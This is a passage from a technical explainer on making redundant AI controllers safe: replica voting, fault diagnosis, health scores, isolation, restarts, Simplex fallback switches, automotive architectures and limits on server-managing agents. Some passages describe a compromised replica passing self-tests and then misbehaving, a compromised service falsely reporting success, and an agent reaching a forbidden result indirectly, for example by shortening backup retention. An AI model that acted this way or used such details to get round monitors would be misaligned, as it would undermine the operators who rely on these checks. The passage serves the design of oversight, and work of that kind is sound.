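| Only one holds | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Neither holds | 0.08% | 0.03% |

Voting on the conditions allows more correct deletions, but also more wrong ones. For an action that can't be undone, voting on the action is safer.

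Voting in stages can also reverse a majority. In an example from Boiten, nine replicas form three groups of three. All three members of one group choose option 1. In each of the other two groups, one member chooses option 1 and two choose option 2. Option 1 has five of the nine votes, but option 2 wins two of the three groups, so it wins overall. The same could happen if replicas at three data centres vote locally and each centre then casts one vote.

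Designers can avoid both problems by having the replicas vote on complete plans and counting all the votes together. If the replicas need to vote on conditions, designers can require unanimity on each one before an irreversible action. In the example, B's doubt about the backup or C's doubt about the servers would then be enough to keep the volume until a program had checked the storage system directly.

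## Finding, isolating and replacing a faulty replica

A vote can stop a wrong figure from reaching the pump, but it doesn't remove the replica that produced it. If D proposes 10% while A, B and C propose 60%, the pump runs at 60%, but D may propose another wrong figure a second later. Engineers say that the vote has masked the fault. Diagnosing the fault means working out which replica is broken, so that it can be repaired before a second one breaks.

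Suppose each replica breaks once in 100 days on average. If D is broken for an hour, the chance that A, B or C also breaks in that hour is about 1 in 800. If the voter masks D's fault so well that nobody notices for a month, the chance rises to about 60%.

### The evidence against a replica

The most common sign that a replica is faulty is that the others outvote it. This is weak evidence, since the Space Shuttle's computers also outvoted healthy computers when their inputs differed.

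A missed deadline is hard to attribute because either the replica or the network may have caused the delay. *Axo*, by Mohiuddin, Saab and colleagues, describes a system for controllers that run on ordinary computers. The equipment discards late commands and reports to every replica which commands arrived in time. If a replica sends commands to several devices after one calculation and at least one command arrives in time, Axo doesn't count the calculation as late. It treats a replica as crashed when its latest command is older than the latest from any other replica by more than a set limit, which was half a second in the tests. It therefore doesn't treat replicas as crashed when they all go quiet together.

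In a self-test, a replica processes a stored reading with a known answer, such as 80 °C and 60%. A checksum, a short number calculated from the model's weights, can reveal a flipped bit in memory. But a self-test covers only the cases its designers chose, and an attacker who controls D can make it pass the test and misbehave afterwards.

Two contradictory messages signed by the same replica are the strongest evidence of a fault, since anyone who holds both can verify that the replica, or someone with its key, broke the protocol. A replica that sends the same wrong figure to everyone never produces such evidence.

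### Five replicas that test one another

Replicas can also test one another. In the model that Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien analysed in 1967, a fault-free unit always reports correctly on the units it tests, but a faulty unit may report anything. Identifying up to t faulty units from one set of results requires at least 2t + 1 units, each tested by at least t others.

Five replicas can therefore identify two faulty ones. Suppose D and E are faulty and every replica tests all the others.

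| Tester | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B | Pass | – | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | – | Fail | Fail |
| D | Fail | Fail | Pass | – | Pass |
| E | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | – |

D and E each have three "fail" reports, and no other replica has more than two. This holds whatever D and E report, because all the fault-free replicas, of which there are at least three, report a faulty replica as failed. Only faulty replicas report a healthy one as failed, and there are at most two of them.

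Four replicas can't identify a faulty pair by testing each other. If A and B pass each other and fail C and D, while C and D pass each other and fail A and B, either pair could be the faulty one.

Five replicas are enough only if a reliable observer sees all the reports. If the replicas diagnose faults themselves, they must first reach Byzantine agreement on the reports, which takes seven replicas if the messages are unsigned.

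The model also assumes that a fault-free tester never misses a fault, which is unrealistic for learned controllers. If A and B were trained on the same records, each may approve the other's wrong response to a temperature missing from those records.

### Temporary faults and lasting ones

Most detected errors are temporary, so a system that evicts a replica after one error will mostly evict healthy replicas. A simple error count only delays the problem, because every replica eventually reaches the limit. The usual remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of each error in the count as it ages.

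Axo gives each replica a health score. On a scale from −100 to 100, with a new replica starting at 100, the rule is

new score = α × old score ± (1 − α) × 100

with a plus sign after a timely calculation and a minus sign after a late one. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the past has. The same rule works for wrong pump speeds.

With α = 0.9, one error lowers the score from 100 to 80, and ten correct results bring it back to 93. Seven errors in a row lower it to 80, 62, 46, 31, 18, 6 and −4. If the threshold is 0, the system acts after seven seconds. If a replica is wrong every third second, its score never falls below 26. If it is wrong every other second, its score crosses the threshold at the 15th error, after about half a minute.

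A higher α reduces false alarms but delays the restart of a faulty replica. With α = 0.5, a single error brings the score to 0 and triggers a restart, while with α = 0.99, this takes 69 errors in a row.

In Axo, a replica restarts itself at one threshold, and the other replicas order it to restart at a lower one. With thresholds of 0 and −20, D would restart itself after seven consecutive errors, and the others would order the restart after nine if it had not. A self-restart is faster because no order has to cross the network. Each replica also saves the time of the report that led to its last restart, so that a delayed order about the same fault doesn't trigger a second restart.

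Mohiuddin and colleagues tested Axo on a small electricity grid with a battery and a set of heaters. Only 32 of about 10 million calculations took longer than the permitted 10 milliseconds. They then cut the limit to 7 milliseconds to provoke more faults. The two replicas restarted 38 times, and the system met its target, a valid command every 100 milliseconds, 99.86% of the time. In a separate test with a pendulum balanced on a cart, Axo reduced the time outside the permitted range from 20% to 2% in the mildest scenario and from 54% to 6% in the harshest. The test combined masking with recovery, so it doesn't show how much recovery contributed.

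A decaying score works well for detecting frequent, small errors but poorly for rare, serious ones, because a replica that deletes the wrong storage volume once a month would have a nearly perfect score. Designers can subtract more for more harmful errors, or suspend a replica after a single error of the worst kind.

### What a wrong eviction costs

A group of four replicas that loses one can no longer tolerate a Byzantine fault. Suppose replica D is faulty but the system removes A by mistake, leaving B, C and D. If the quorum stays at three, D can block every decision by refusing to vote. If the designers lower it to two, D can vote for 60% with B and for 10% with C, so B and C decide on different values.

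Evicting a replica that is actually faulty does less damage, because the three remaining replicas are healthy and can still form a quorum of three. But until a replacement arrives, one more crash would break the quorum and send the pump to full flow.

Restarting a replica takes less work than evicting it and clears most temporary faults. A sensible sequence is to ignore an isolated error, restart a replica whose score crosses the threshold, and evict it for repair if it needs, say, a third restart in one day.

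### When the majority is wrong

deVadoss and Artzt suggest a supervisor that flags, restarts or replaces an AI model if it departs too often from the consensus. This can remove the only replica that is right.

Suppose A, B and C were trained on records with no reading above 95 °C, while D was trained on records from a hotter plant. At 97 °C, A, B and C propose 20% and D proposes 100%. D's score, calculated as described above, falls below 0 after seven seconds, and the system evicts it. The remaining replicas agree with each other while the vessel overheats. Before the eviction, the disagreement could have alerted an operator.

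Suppose D fails alone on 0.9% of days, and on another 0.1% A, B and C share an error that D doesn't make. D is then the lone dissenter on about 1% of days, and it is right on a tenth of those days. The more D differs from the others, the more often they will outvote it, so the rule tends to remove the replica that the designers added for variety.

A replay test can distinguish some of these cases. The supervisor runs D's model on a second machine on the same input, using settings that make the calculation repeatable. If the second machine gives a different answer, D's hardware or memory is probably at fault. If it also gives 100%, the disagreement comes from what the models have learned, and evicting D would not resolve it.

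Missed deadlines, bad checksums and contradictory signatures can therefore justify automatic eviction, but disagreement alone should not. When a replica only disagrees with the others, the system needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a reading from a second temperature sensor, before evicting it. If the system has to suspend D before that evidence arrives, it can keep showing D's proposals to the operator.

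### Isolation

Isolation has to remove a replica's access to actuators, its credentials and its vote. Taking away D's vote achieves little if D can still send commands to the pump.

Isolating D is fairly simple for the pump. If every command passes through the voter, the voter can ignore D's channel, and a switch can disconnect D from the network. An agent that manages servers is much harder to isolate. It may hold passwords, access keys and temporary tokens that stay valid until they expire. It may also have queued jobs, scheduled tasks or created accounts that keep working after its process stops. Short-lived tokens and a full record of what each replica has created make the clean-up easier.

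The supervisor should first revoke D's access to actuators, since D can do harm through them. It should then copy D's memory and logs before restarting D, because a restart may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

If any single replica can order an isolation, a faulty D can isolate A, B and C one after another. Axo lets one replica order another to restart, which is acceptable only because its design assumes that replicas may be late or crash but never send false information. If one of four replicas is Byzantine, requiring matching orders from two replicas ensures that at least one of them is fault-free. But D and a fault-free replica that makes a wrong diagnosis could still isolate a healthy one. Requiring orders from three replicas is safer and still lets A, B and C isolate D. The system can also allow only one automatic isolation at a time and require a person to approve the next.

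Designers can also put the decision in a protected part of each computer. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) assumes that every machine has two sections. The replica runs in one and may fail in any way. A small control program runs in the other, where it may crash but never misbehaves, and it can force the replica to restart. The protected section can be built with a separate processor or a thin layer of verified software. The approach depends on that section being sound, since a flaw in it could affect every machine.

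Someone should also check that the isolation worked, for example by trying D's old credentials. A compromised service may falsely report success, as in the attacks on SAGA.

### State transfer and periodic restarts

A replacement replica needs the same state as the others. deVadoss and Artzt point out that a model that classifies each image separately can start with the next image, while an agent with a memory or an unfinished plan needs the current state. A pump controller falls between the two. It may need only a smoothed temperature and a record of whether it is in emergency mode, but without that record it could order 75% while the others order 100%.

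A replacement replica shouldn't rely on a single source for its state. If at most one replica is faulty, it can accept a state once two replicas have sent identical copies, then process any log entries that have arrived since. It can also run temporarily without a vote so the supervisor can compare its proposals with the others'. In a design by Matović (2024), in *Cybersecurity of Critical Information Infrastructure and Control*, the voter has spare channels for this. The voter ignores the replacements' proposals until a trusted manager switches to the new set of replicas with a single write to a register.

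Some faults leave no evidence, since an attacker may take over D and wait until a second replica is also under control. Castro and Liskov used periodic restarts with PBFT, which limit the time available for this. A restart removes the intruder but not the weakness that let the intruder in, so Matović recommends also changing the replica, for example by rearranging its memory, before an attacker can work out how to break into more than f replicas.

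A restarting replica can't vote, so restarts use up redundancy as well. Let k be the number of replicas that may restart at once. The quorum must then be available without the f faulty replicas and the k restarting ones, so q ≤ n − f − k. Combined with the earlier condition 2q − n ≥ f + 1, this gives

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

The pump needs six replicas, with a quorum of four, to tolerate one Byzantine fault while one replica restarts. With only four replicas, it briefly loses that tolerance during each restart, so the operator should restart them one at a time when the temperature is steady.

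### Recovery while the plant coasts

Many plants can run briefly without a new command. In an earlier example, with the vessel at 80 °C, the pump could hold its old speed for at most 4.5 seconds. *Consensual Resilient Control* (Matovic, Graczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that can work with f + 1 replicas instead of the usual 2f + 1, because it lets the plant run without new commands while faulty replicas recover.

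With two replicas, it might work as follows:

1. In the first second, A and B both propose 60%, and the voter accepts it.
2. In the next, interference makes A propose 10% while B proposes 65%. The voter has no match, so the pump stays at 60%.
3. Both replicas reset and process the same reading again. A now proposes 65%, but a fault makes B propose 30%. A's figure matches the one B gave a second earlier, and the voter accepts 65%.

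The number of cycles needed to collect enough votes is (f + 1)/(n − f), rounded up.

| Faults tolerated | Replicas | Cycles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |

Three cycles on the pump take three seconds, within the 4.5-second limit. Matović cites research in which some electric steering systems could miss up to 17 deadlines.

The replicas have to reset within one cycle, which is difficult when a controller carries information from one cycle to the next, as many do. A common type keeps a running total of past temperature errors, which a restart would erase. Matović solves this by storing the information in error-corrected memory that the replicas can read but not change. Each replica proposes updates to this memory along with its command, and the voter applies both only when f + 1 proposals match. The control program can then begin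 every cycle with a clean working memory, which removes anything a fault or an attacker left there. Matović built a pendulum on a motorised cart to demonstrate the method.

The reset has to clear the fault, though. Suppose A has a mistake in its learned weights and proposes 10% for the same reading in both cycles, while B proposes 65% twice. The vote is tied at two each if the voter counts both of a replica's votes, or at one each if it counts only one vote per replica. A learned error is permanent because a reset doesn't clear it, and Matović leaves permanent faults to a separate replacement procedure. Replicas that hold a large internal state, such as a language-model agent's conversation, would also have to produce matching updates to that state, which is much harder than matching a few numbers.

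### Deciding when to restart

When it is unclear whether a replica is faulty, restarting it too early wastes capacity, and waiting too long lets faults accumulate. In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, Hammar and Stadler (2024) compare managing replicas to two old problems in operations research. Deciding when to restart a replica is like deciding when to replace a worn machine, and deciding how many replicas to run is like restocking a warehouse.

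Hammar and Li drop that work's assumption that replicas fail independently. In their simulations, a healthy replica has a 5% chance of failing in each time step, plus another 5% for every faulty replica it is linked to. On their test system, replicas were linked if they ran the same software version.

The control programs can't directly observe whether a replica is faulty, so they update the probability of a fault using alert counts from monitoring software. Suppose a burst of alerts is ten times as likely from a faulty replica as from a healthy one. Starting at 5%, the probability of a fault rises to 34% after one burst, 84% after two and 98% after three, ignoring any new faults in the meantime. A simple policy, which Hammar and Li use as a baseline, restarts a replica when the probability exceeds 90%, which here happens after the third burst.

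The paper's own method, called rollout, simulates what would happen after a restart and after waiting, assuming the simple policy makes all later decisions, and picks the option with the lower expected penalty. An unnecessary restart adds a penalty of 1, and leaving a faulty replica in service adds 0.2 per step. A further penalty applies whenever more replicas are faulty or restarting than the service can tolerate.

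Considering every combination of restarts quickly becomes impossible as the number of replicas grows. Ten replicas have 1,024 combinations, and 50 have about a million billion. In multi-agent rollout, the replicas' control programs choose one at a time, each taking the earlier choices into account, so ten replicas require comparing only 20 options. In a faster version, all the programs choose at once, and each uses a neural network trained on the slower version's decisions to predict the others' choices.

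Hammar and Li ran both versions on real servers for about two days in total, with simulated cyberattacks, network failures and power cuts. Each time step lasted about 30 seconds. With ten replicas, the total cost was 146 for the turn-taking version, 173 for the faster one and 209 for the simple policy. The turn-taking version restarted a faulty replica after 1.3 steps on average, or about 40 seconds, compared with 15.1 steps, or about seven and a half minutes, when every replica was restarted once in 20 steps. With 50 replicas, only the faster version was practical, and it cut costs by up to 45% compared with periodic restarts.

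In a simulation of 70 replicas with a heavy penalty for disruption, poor coordination made the faster version's cost 43% higher than the simple policy's. Each program had chosen its actions as if the others would follow the simple policy. The trained predictor removed this problem.

These are strong results for ordinary online services, though the alert patterns came from the same test system. An AI controller that confidently proposes the wrong pump speed, however, may trigger no alert, and better timing can't help if the restarted model makes the same mistake.

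### Replacing a learned controller

A fresh copy repeats any error the old one learned, so the main alternatives are an earlier version of the model and a model trained differently. Which one helps depends on the cause of the fault.

| Cause of the fault | Fresh copy | Earlier version | Differently trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in memory | Fixes it | Fixes it | Fixes it |
| Mistake introduced by the latest update | Repeats it | Fixes it | Probably avoids it |
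| Gap in the training records | Repeats it | Usually repeats it | Avoids it only if its records fill the gap |
| False belief in the agent's memory | Repeats it if it receives the memory | Repeats it if it receives the memory | May repeat it if it receives the memory |

An earlier version has a service record, and operators can usually restore it quickly. But it brings back every mistake that later updates corrected. It may also be incompatible with newer tools or with the format of the current state, so operators should test rolling back before they need to do it.

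A differently trained model is the better choice when the error predates the last update, although models from different companies also share many mistakes. It takes more preparation because its normal proposals may differ from the others' by several points, so the voter may need a wider tolerance. A weak substitute can also outvote a stronger replica. Designers should therefore test the model with the group before keeping it as a spare.

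If the fault is in the model that all four replicas use, replacing one replica does nothing. The operator has to replace enough replicas that the ones still running the old model can't form a quorum on their own. For the pump, that means at least two of the four. With two replaced, the pump goes to full flow whenever the old and new models disagree.

### Removing a false belief

The last row of the table is a particular problem for language-model agents, because state transfer can carry the cause of the failure to the replacement. In an example from He and Yu's work on Epistemic State Replication, a brief network fault leads an agent to believe that Database 3 has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and records that all traffic should go to Database 1. If an operator restores Database 3 but doesn't change the agent's memory, the agent reads in its memory that the database has crashed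 and shuts it down again.

Since each belief in their design lists its sources, the system can follow the links forward from a false belief to everything that depends on it. Suppose the agent's memory contains four beliefs:

| Belief | Based on | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Database 3 has crashed | Failed connection attempts | Withdrawn |
| All traffic should go to Database 1 | The crash | Withdrawn |
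| Database 1 needs more memory | The diverted traffic and a reading of 92% memory use | Checked again using the reading alone |
| The load balancer is responding normally | Its own measurements | Kept |

Deleting everything that depends on the crash would remove too much. The third belief, for example, has one bad source and one good one, so the system uses a model to assess whether the belief still holds on the good source alone. If a check confirms that it does, the system saves it as a new belief with a corrected list of sources. He and Yu prove that the final memory contains no belief that still relies on the false one, and that unrelated beliefs survive.

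The proof assumes that the lists of sources are complete. If the agent used the supposed crash in its reasoning but the system did not record the link, the resulting belief stays. Someone must also identify the false belief before the method can be used. In He and Yu's simulation, the researchers had planted it.

The evidence log is permanent, so the failed connection attempts remain in it after the rollback, and an agent that reads them again could reach the same conclusion. The operator should add an entry recording that the network failed and the database was running. This entry also helps when nobody can tell which belief was false. In that case, the replacement can start with the log and no inherited beliefs, though it has to work out everything else again.

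## Automatic fallback to a simpler controller

Restarting or replacing one replica doesn't help if the others share its mistake. The plant then needs a simpler, separately built fallback controller that takes over when the replicas are not trusted.

NASA was concerned that a software error could affect all four of the Space Shuttle's main computers. According to Lala and Harper, it therefore added a fifth with the same hardware but separately written software, which could continue the ascent or bring the vehicle home. The crew had to switch to it by hand. A reactor vessel that warms by 2 °C a second may not leave enough time for a manual switch, so it needs an automatic one.

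The best-known design with such a switch is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- A capable but unproven controller normally runs the plant. For the pump, this is the four replicas and their voter.
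- A simple controller, which engineers have proved safe, waits in reserve.
- A switch monitors the plant and passes control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo says Sha also showed that splitting a development budget between several different versions of a complex program can either raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working matters more than how different the versions are.

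### The switch at 86 °C

Suppose the vessel must stay below 100 °C and can warm by at most 2 °C a second. The fallback controller orders full flow, which takes six seconds to stop the rise. The vessel could warm by another 12 °C in that time, so the fallback must take over below 88 °C.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. Here it is every temperature below 88 °C. The switch reads the thermometer once a second, and the vessel may warm by 2 °C before the next reading, so the switch has to act 2 °C earlier:

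100 − 2 × (6 + 1) = 86

At 85.9 °C, the switch can leave the replicas in charge because the next reading will be 87.9 °C at most. If it also left them in charge at 86.5 °C, the vessel could reach 88.5 °C by the next reading and then peak at 100.5 °C.

Automatic fallback protects the vessel when all the replicas make the same error, which voting can't do. Suppose all four replicas have learned to propose 20% at 85 °C, so the voter slows the pump. A second later, the vessel is at 87 °C and the switch hands the pump to the fallback, so the temperature peaks at 99 °C or lower. Because the switch checks the state of the plant and ignores how many replicas agree, a common-mode fault in the replicas can't defeat it unless the same cause also affects the switch, the fallback or the thermometer they use.

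### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation is reliable only if its figures are accurate. The table shows how hot the vessel could get if one assumption is wrong and the thermometer reads just under 86 °C.

| What is wrong | Highest possible temperature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just under 100 °C |
| The vessel can warm by 3 °C a second | 107 °C |
| A worn pump takes nine seconds to stop the rise | 106 °C |
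| The thermometer reads 3 °C too low | 103 °C |
| The switch is stuck | No limit |

The first two errors are in the plant model. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical failures can change how a plant behaves, so a Simplex design made for the healthy plant may no longer work. The worn pump, for example, weakens the fallback just when the plant needs it.

Designers can add a safety margin, but the switching temperature has to stay above the vessel's normal running temperature of about 80 °C. If they allow for both a rise of 3 °C a second and a nine-second delay, the switch has to act at 100 − 3 × (9 + 1) = 70 °C, and the replicas would never be in control.

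The Simplex architecture depends on verifying both the fallback controller and the logic that switches to it, according to *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014). Verifying the switching logic is feasible when it only compares one temperature with a single threshold, but becomes harder as the switching rule grows more sophisticated.

### Finding a larger recoverable region

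The 86 °C rule assumes that the vessel keeps warming at the full rate for six seconds and then suddenly stops warming. A more accurate model would let the replicas stay in control for longer. Suppose engineers can show that under full flow the warming rate v falls steadily by a third of a degree per second every second. The vessel then warms by another 1.5v² degrees before it stops warming. When v is 2 °C per second, that is 6 °C over six seconds.

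Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use a general method for proving such regions. A barrier certificate is a function of the plant's state that is zero or higher in every unsafe state. If it starts below zero, it must also stay below zero while the fallback is in control. For a warming vessel at temperature T, this function works:

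B = T + 1.5v² − 100

If T is 100 °C or more, B can't be negative. Under full flow, T rises at the rate v while 1.5v² falls at the same rate, so B stays constant until the warming stops. A vessel that starts with a negative B therefore never reaches 100 °C.

At the maximum rate of 2 °C a second, the recoverable region now extends to 94 °C, and the switch can happen as late as 92 °C. The extra 6 °C depends entirely on the claim about how quickly the warming slows.

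Software can also do some of the safety analysis while the plant is running. Bak and colleagues use real-time reachability, which calculates every state the plant could reach in the next short period. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several such methods. The one that needs the least computation predicts only one control period ahead, but it is overcautious if the region proven safe is small. Some designs try to extend that region whenever a prediction falls outside it. Others check a sequence of proposed commands, and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

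Looking ahead also lets the switch take the replicas' proposal into account. Suppose the vessel is at 87 °C and the fallback can recover from anything below 88 °C. If the replicas propose 90%, the vessel can reach at most 87.5 °C in the next second, so they can stay in control. If they propose 20%, it could reach 89 °C, so the fallback has to take over.

### Switching too early and too often

A switch that acts too early wastes the capable controller's abilities. If normal batches briefly reach 87 °C, the 86 °C rule will send the pump to full flow every time and may chill the batches unnecessarily. Operators who see this every day will be tempted to disable the switch.

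Handing control back can cause chattering, which is rapid switching between the replicas and the fallback. Suppose the switch returns control as soon as the vessel cools below 86 °C. The replicas again propose 20%, the vessel warms, and the fallback takes over again. The vessel stays below 100 °C, but it spends much of its time close to that limit while the pump repeatedly speeds up and slows down.

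In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the switch can return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. For the vessel, the rule might require ten minutes below 80 °C. This limits chattering to six takeovers an hour but doesn't remove its cause, because replicas that are wrong only at 85 °C will work correctly at 80 °C. The switch should therefore count takeovers and, after perhaps the third in a day, leave the fallback in control until an engineer has found the cause.

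While the simpler controller runs the pump, the replicas' commands have no effect, and their running totals of past temperature errors may grow very large. If the replicas regain control with these totals, they may command an extreme pump speed. Designers can prevent this by resetting the totals and limiting how quickly the speed can change.

### When the switch depends on a neural network

The proof for the vessel doesn't depend on how the capable controller works, so that controller can be a neural network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the architecture to two systems with deep-learning components and notes that engineers have to design a separate switching rule for each system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends the idea to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. The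 model may propose anything, but it can act on the plant only while the safety conditions hold, and the fallback doesn't need to match its abilities.

Measuring the plant's state can be harder than controlling it. The switch can read a vessel's temperature directly from a thermometer, but a car has no instrument that directly measures whether a person is about to step into the road. The car usually estimates this with a neural network. If the switch uses the same network, its safety check will also fail to account for any person the network misses.

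*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car with a second perception system that uses no AI. Monitors check the learned perception system, and the car can switch to the conventional one. The car also records difficult cases so that engineers can retrain the network on them. The conventional system will probably recognise fewer kinds of object, but it may only need to find a clear path to a stop.

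### Majority vote, cross-checking pair, or doer and checker

Designers of automated cars have three main ways to arrange redundant controllers. In a majority vote, three channels each plan the whole drive and a voter compares their plans. In a cross-checking pair, one unit issues commands and a second checks them, like the paired channels in the Airbus flight computers. In a doer/checker/fallback design, the doer drives, the checker judges whether the doer's plan is safe, and the fallback stops the car if it isn't. This last design is close to Simplex, though its checker may be too complex to verify fully.

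A cross-checking pair needs a backup because the pair can't continue once its members disagree. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević also point out that the monitor may reject a correct command. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) examines a car with a primary control system and a smaller backup. This design needs fewer components than full duplication, but the switch must choose among three fallback modes depending on which part has failed.

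The Autonomous, an industry group that the supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019, published a comparison of such designs in late 2023, which Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises. The group assessed the designs on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and how well they handle the limits of components that are working correctly. It judged designs with a doer, a checker and a fallback to be the most suitable, but found it hard to ensure that the parts are independent enough.

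Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) quantify the dependability of the group's four reference designs in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, using a mathematical model of a self-driving car on motorways. In the model, each complex part fails once every 100,000 hours on average, and 12.5% of these failures have a shared cause. A failed part gives wrong outputs 30% of the time and otherwise gives no output. If no controller is usable, the car carries out a stored emergency stop, which succeeds 85% of the time.

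| Design | Safety over 35,000 hours | Average time before the car stops or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doer and fallback, each with its own checker | Highest | Medium |
| Doer and fallback with a shared checker | Second by the end | Short |
| AD-EYE, which checks the doer but not the fallback | Lower than both | Short |
| Majority vote, one disagreement per million hours | High at first, then falls | Among the longest |
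| Majority vote, one disagreement per 10,000 hours | Lowest | Shortest |

Switching to the fallback too readily is dangerous if the safe state is hard to reach. The three voting channels run different software, so they can produce different plans even when all are healthy. If such a disagreement triggers an emergency stop once per 10,000 hours, and the stop has a 15% chance of going wrong, these disagreements alone make the car unsafe about once in 67,000 hours. On the same assumptions, a car with one channel and no voting would become unsafe about once in 250,000 hours.

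*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes the same weakness in designs that compare different perception systems. Many of the differences are insignificant but can still trigger the fallback and stop the car. A checker only has to decide whether a plan is safe, so it can accept either of two equally good plans and avoid some of these stops.

The ranking changes over very long periods. If the cars run until they stop or fail, AD-EYE ends in a safe stop most often, followed by the design with the shared checker. Designs that keep driving after a failure give later failures more chances to cause harm. But the model includes no repairs, and a fleet that inspects its cars every night would avoid much of this risk.

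These results are useful for comparing designs but are not estimates of real accident rates. Drago and colleagues had no established data for the failure rates of different designs, so they gave all complex parts the same rate. The model also treats shared failures as events that happen at random times. A learned mistake would recur whenever the car met the same situation, and might affect both a doer and a checker with similar training. Two of the five researchers work for TTTech Auto, which also started the group behind the earlier report.

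### What car makers disclose

BMW's paper *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. The main channel combines data from all the sensors. Camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) also each provide a separate safety check. If at least two checks find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path.

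BMW therefore combines voting with a fallback. A 2-out-of-3 vote decides when to switch from the main channel to the fallback, so a single sensor can't trigger the switch by detecting an obstacle that isn't there or prevent it by missing a real one.

Separate checks also reduce the amount of testing needed. In an example with illustrative figures, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities cautiously as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian with probability

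p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many. But the smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray blinds two sensors in just one encounter in 10,000, the true probability of failure is about ten times the estimate.

Waymo's published safety reports describe both a backup computer in its cars and independent collision-avoidance systems. These systems constantly scan the road and can slow or stop the car if the primary system doesn't detect or respond to an object in its path. They can therefore catch some errors that the primary computer makes while it is still running, which a backup that activates only after a breakdown would miss.

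### Google's cooling controller

In 2018, Google gave an AI system direct control of cooling in several data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations to the operators. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Google's AI company, said that, to DeepMind's knowledge, no autonomous industrial control system had been deployed on this scale before (*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2018).

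*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded any action it was not confident about, then chose the most efficient remaining action that met a list of safety constraints. A local control system at the data centre checked that action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

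The cooling system's fallback was close to a Simplex design. If the AI broke a constraint, the system automatically moved to a neutral state, and conventional rules could take over the cooling. Software smoothed these transfers to avoid sudden changes, and operators could end AI control at any time.

Monitoring had to continue between the AI's decisions. If the reactor vessel were checked only once every five minutes, the formula would put its switching point at −512 °C, which is below absolute zero. A data centre warms far more slowly than the vessel, but it can still overheat if checks are too far apart.

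Google chose to give up some energy savings by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used. Savings still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, and Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. They don't report how often the backup took over, so the results show that the AI was useful within these limits but provide little evidence of how well the fallback worked.

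### Language-model agents

The 86 °C rule works because physics limits how much the vessel's temperature can change in one second. An agent that manages servers has no similar limit. A single command can take the system from normal operation to permanent data loss, and no equation describes the states from which the system can recover. Designers can create some limits of this kind by restricting the agent, but they get no proof as strong as the one for the vessel.

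The simplest restrictions are fixed policy rules, such as the earlier check that blocks the deletion of a volume still in use. But rules about single commands are often too weak. An agent that may remove at most two servers at a time from a pool of 20 can still remove all of them with ten commands. A rule that the pool must keep at least six servers would block the eighth command.

Agents can cause a forbidden result indirectly. A ban on deleting backups achieves little if the agent can shorten how long the system keeps them. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes anything the designers overlooked, but it also excludes useful repairs they did not foresee.

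Reversible actions are the closest equivalent to a recoverable region. Instead of deleting a storage volume at once, the system can disconnect it and keep it for 72 hours. Suppose an audit runs every 24 hours and restoring a volume takes six. If the first audit misses the mistake, the second will find it within 48 hours, and the volume will be restored within 54. Waiting for a third audit could be too late, because the restoration might not finish until hour 78. The agent must not have permission to shorten the waiting period.

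Lala and Harper note that banks and airline reservation systems already work this way, since audits can usually find and reverse wrong transactions. But nobody can recall a leaked password or undo an outage. Restoring a database to its state at noon may also erase every correct order placed that afternoon.

Trial execution means running a command on a copy of the system first. It works best when the result is easy to check. In Sha's example, a complex program sorts a list, a short program checks whether the result is in order, and a slow but proven program sorts the list again if it isn't. Server changes are harder to check. For example, a new firewall rule may look harmless on a copy with no real traffic, then block thousands of customers on the live system.

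A limited live trial reduces this gap. The system could apply the firewall rule to one server in 100 and automatically restore the old rule if errors increase. The mistake would at first affect only about 1% of traffic. A trial doesn't work for changes that can't be applied to only part of the system, such as altering the structure of a shared database, and it doesn't catch damage that appears only after the trial ends.

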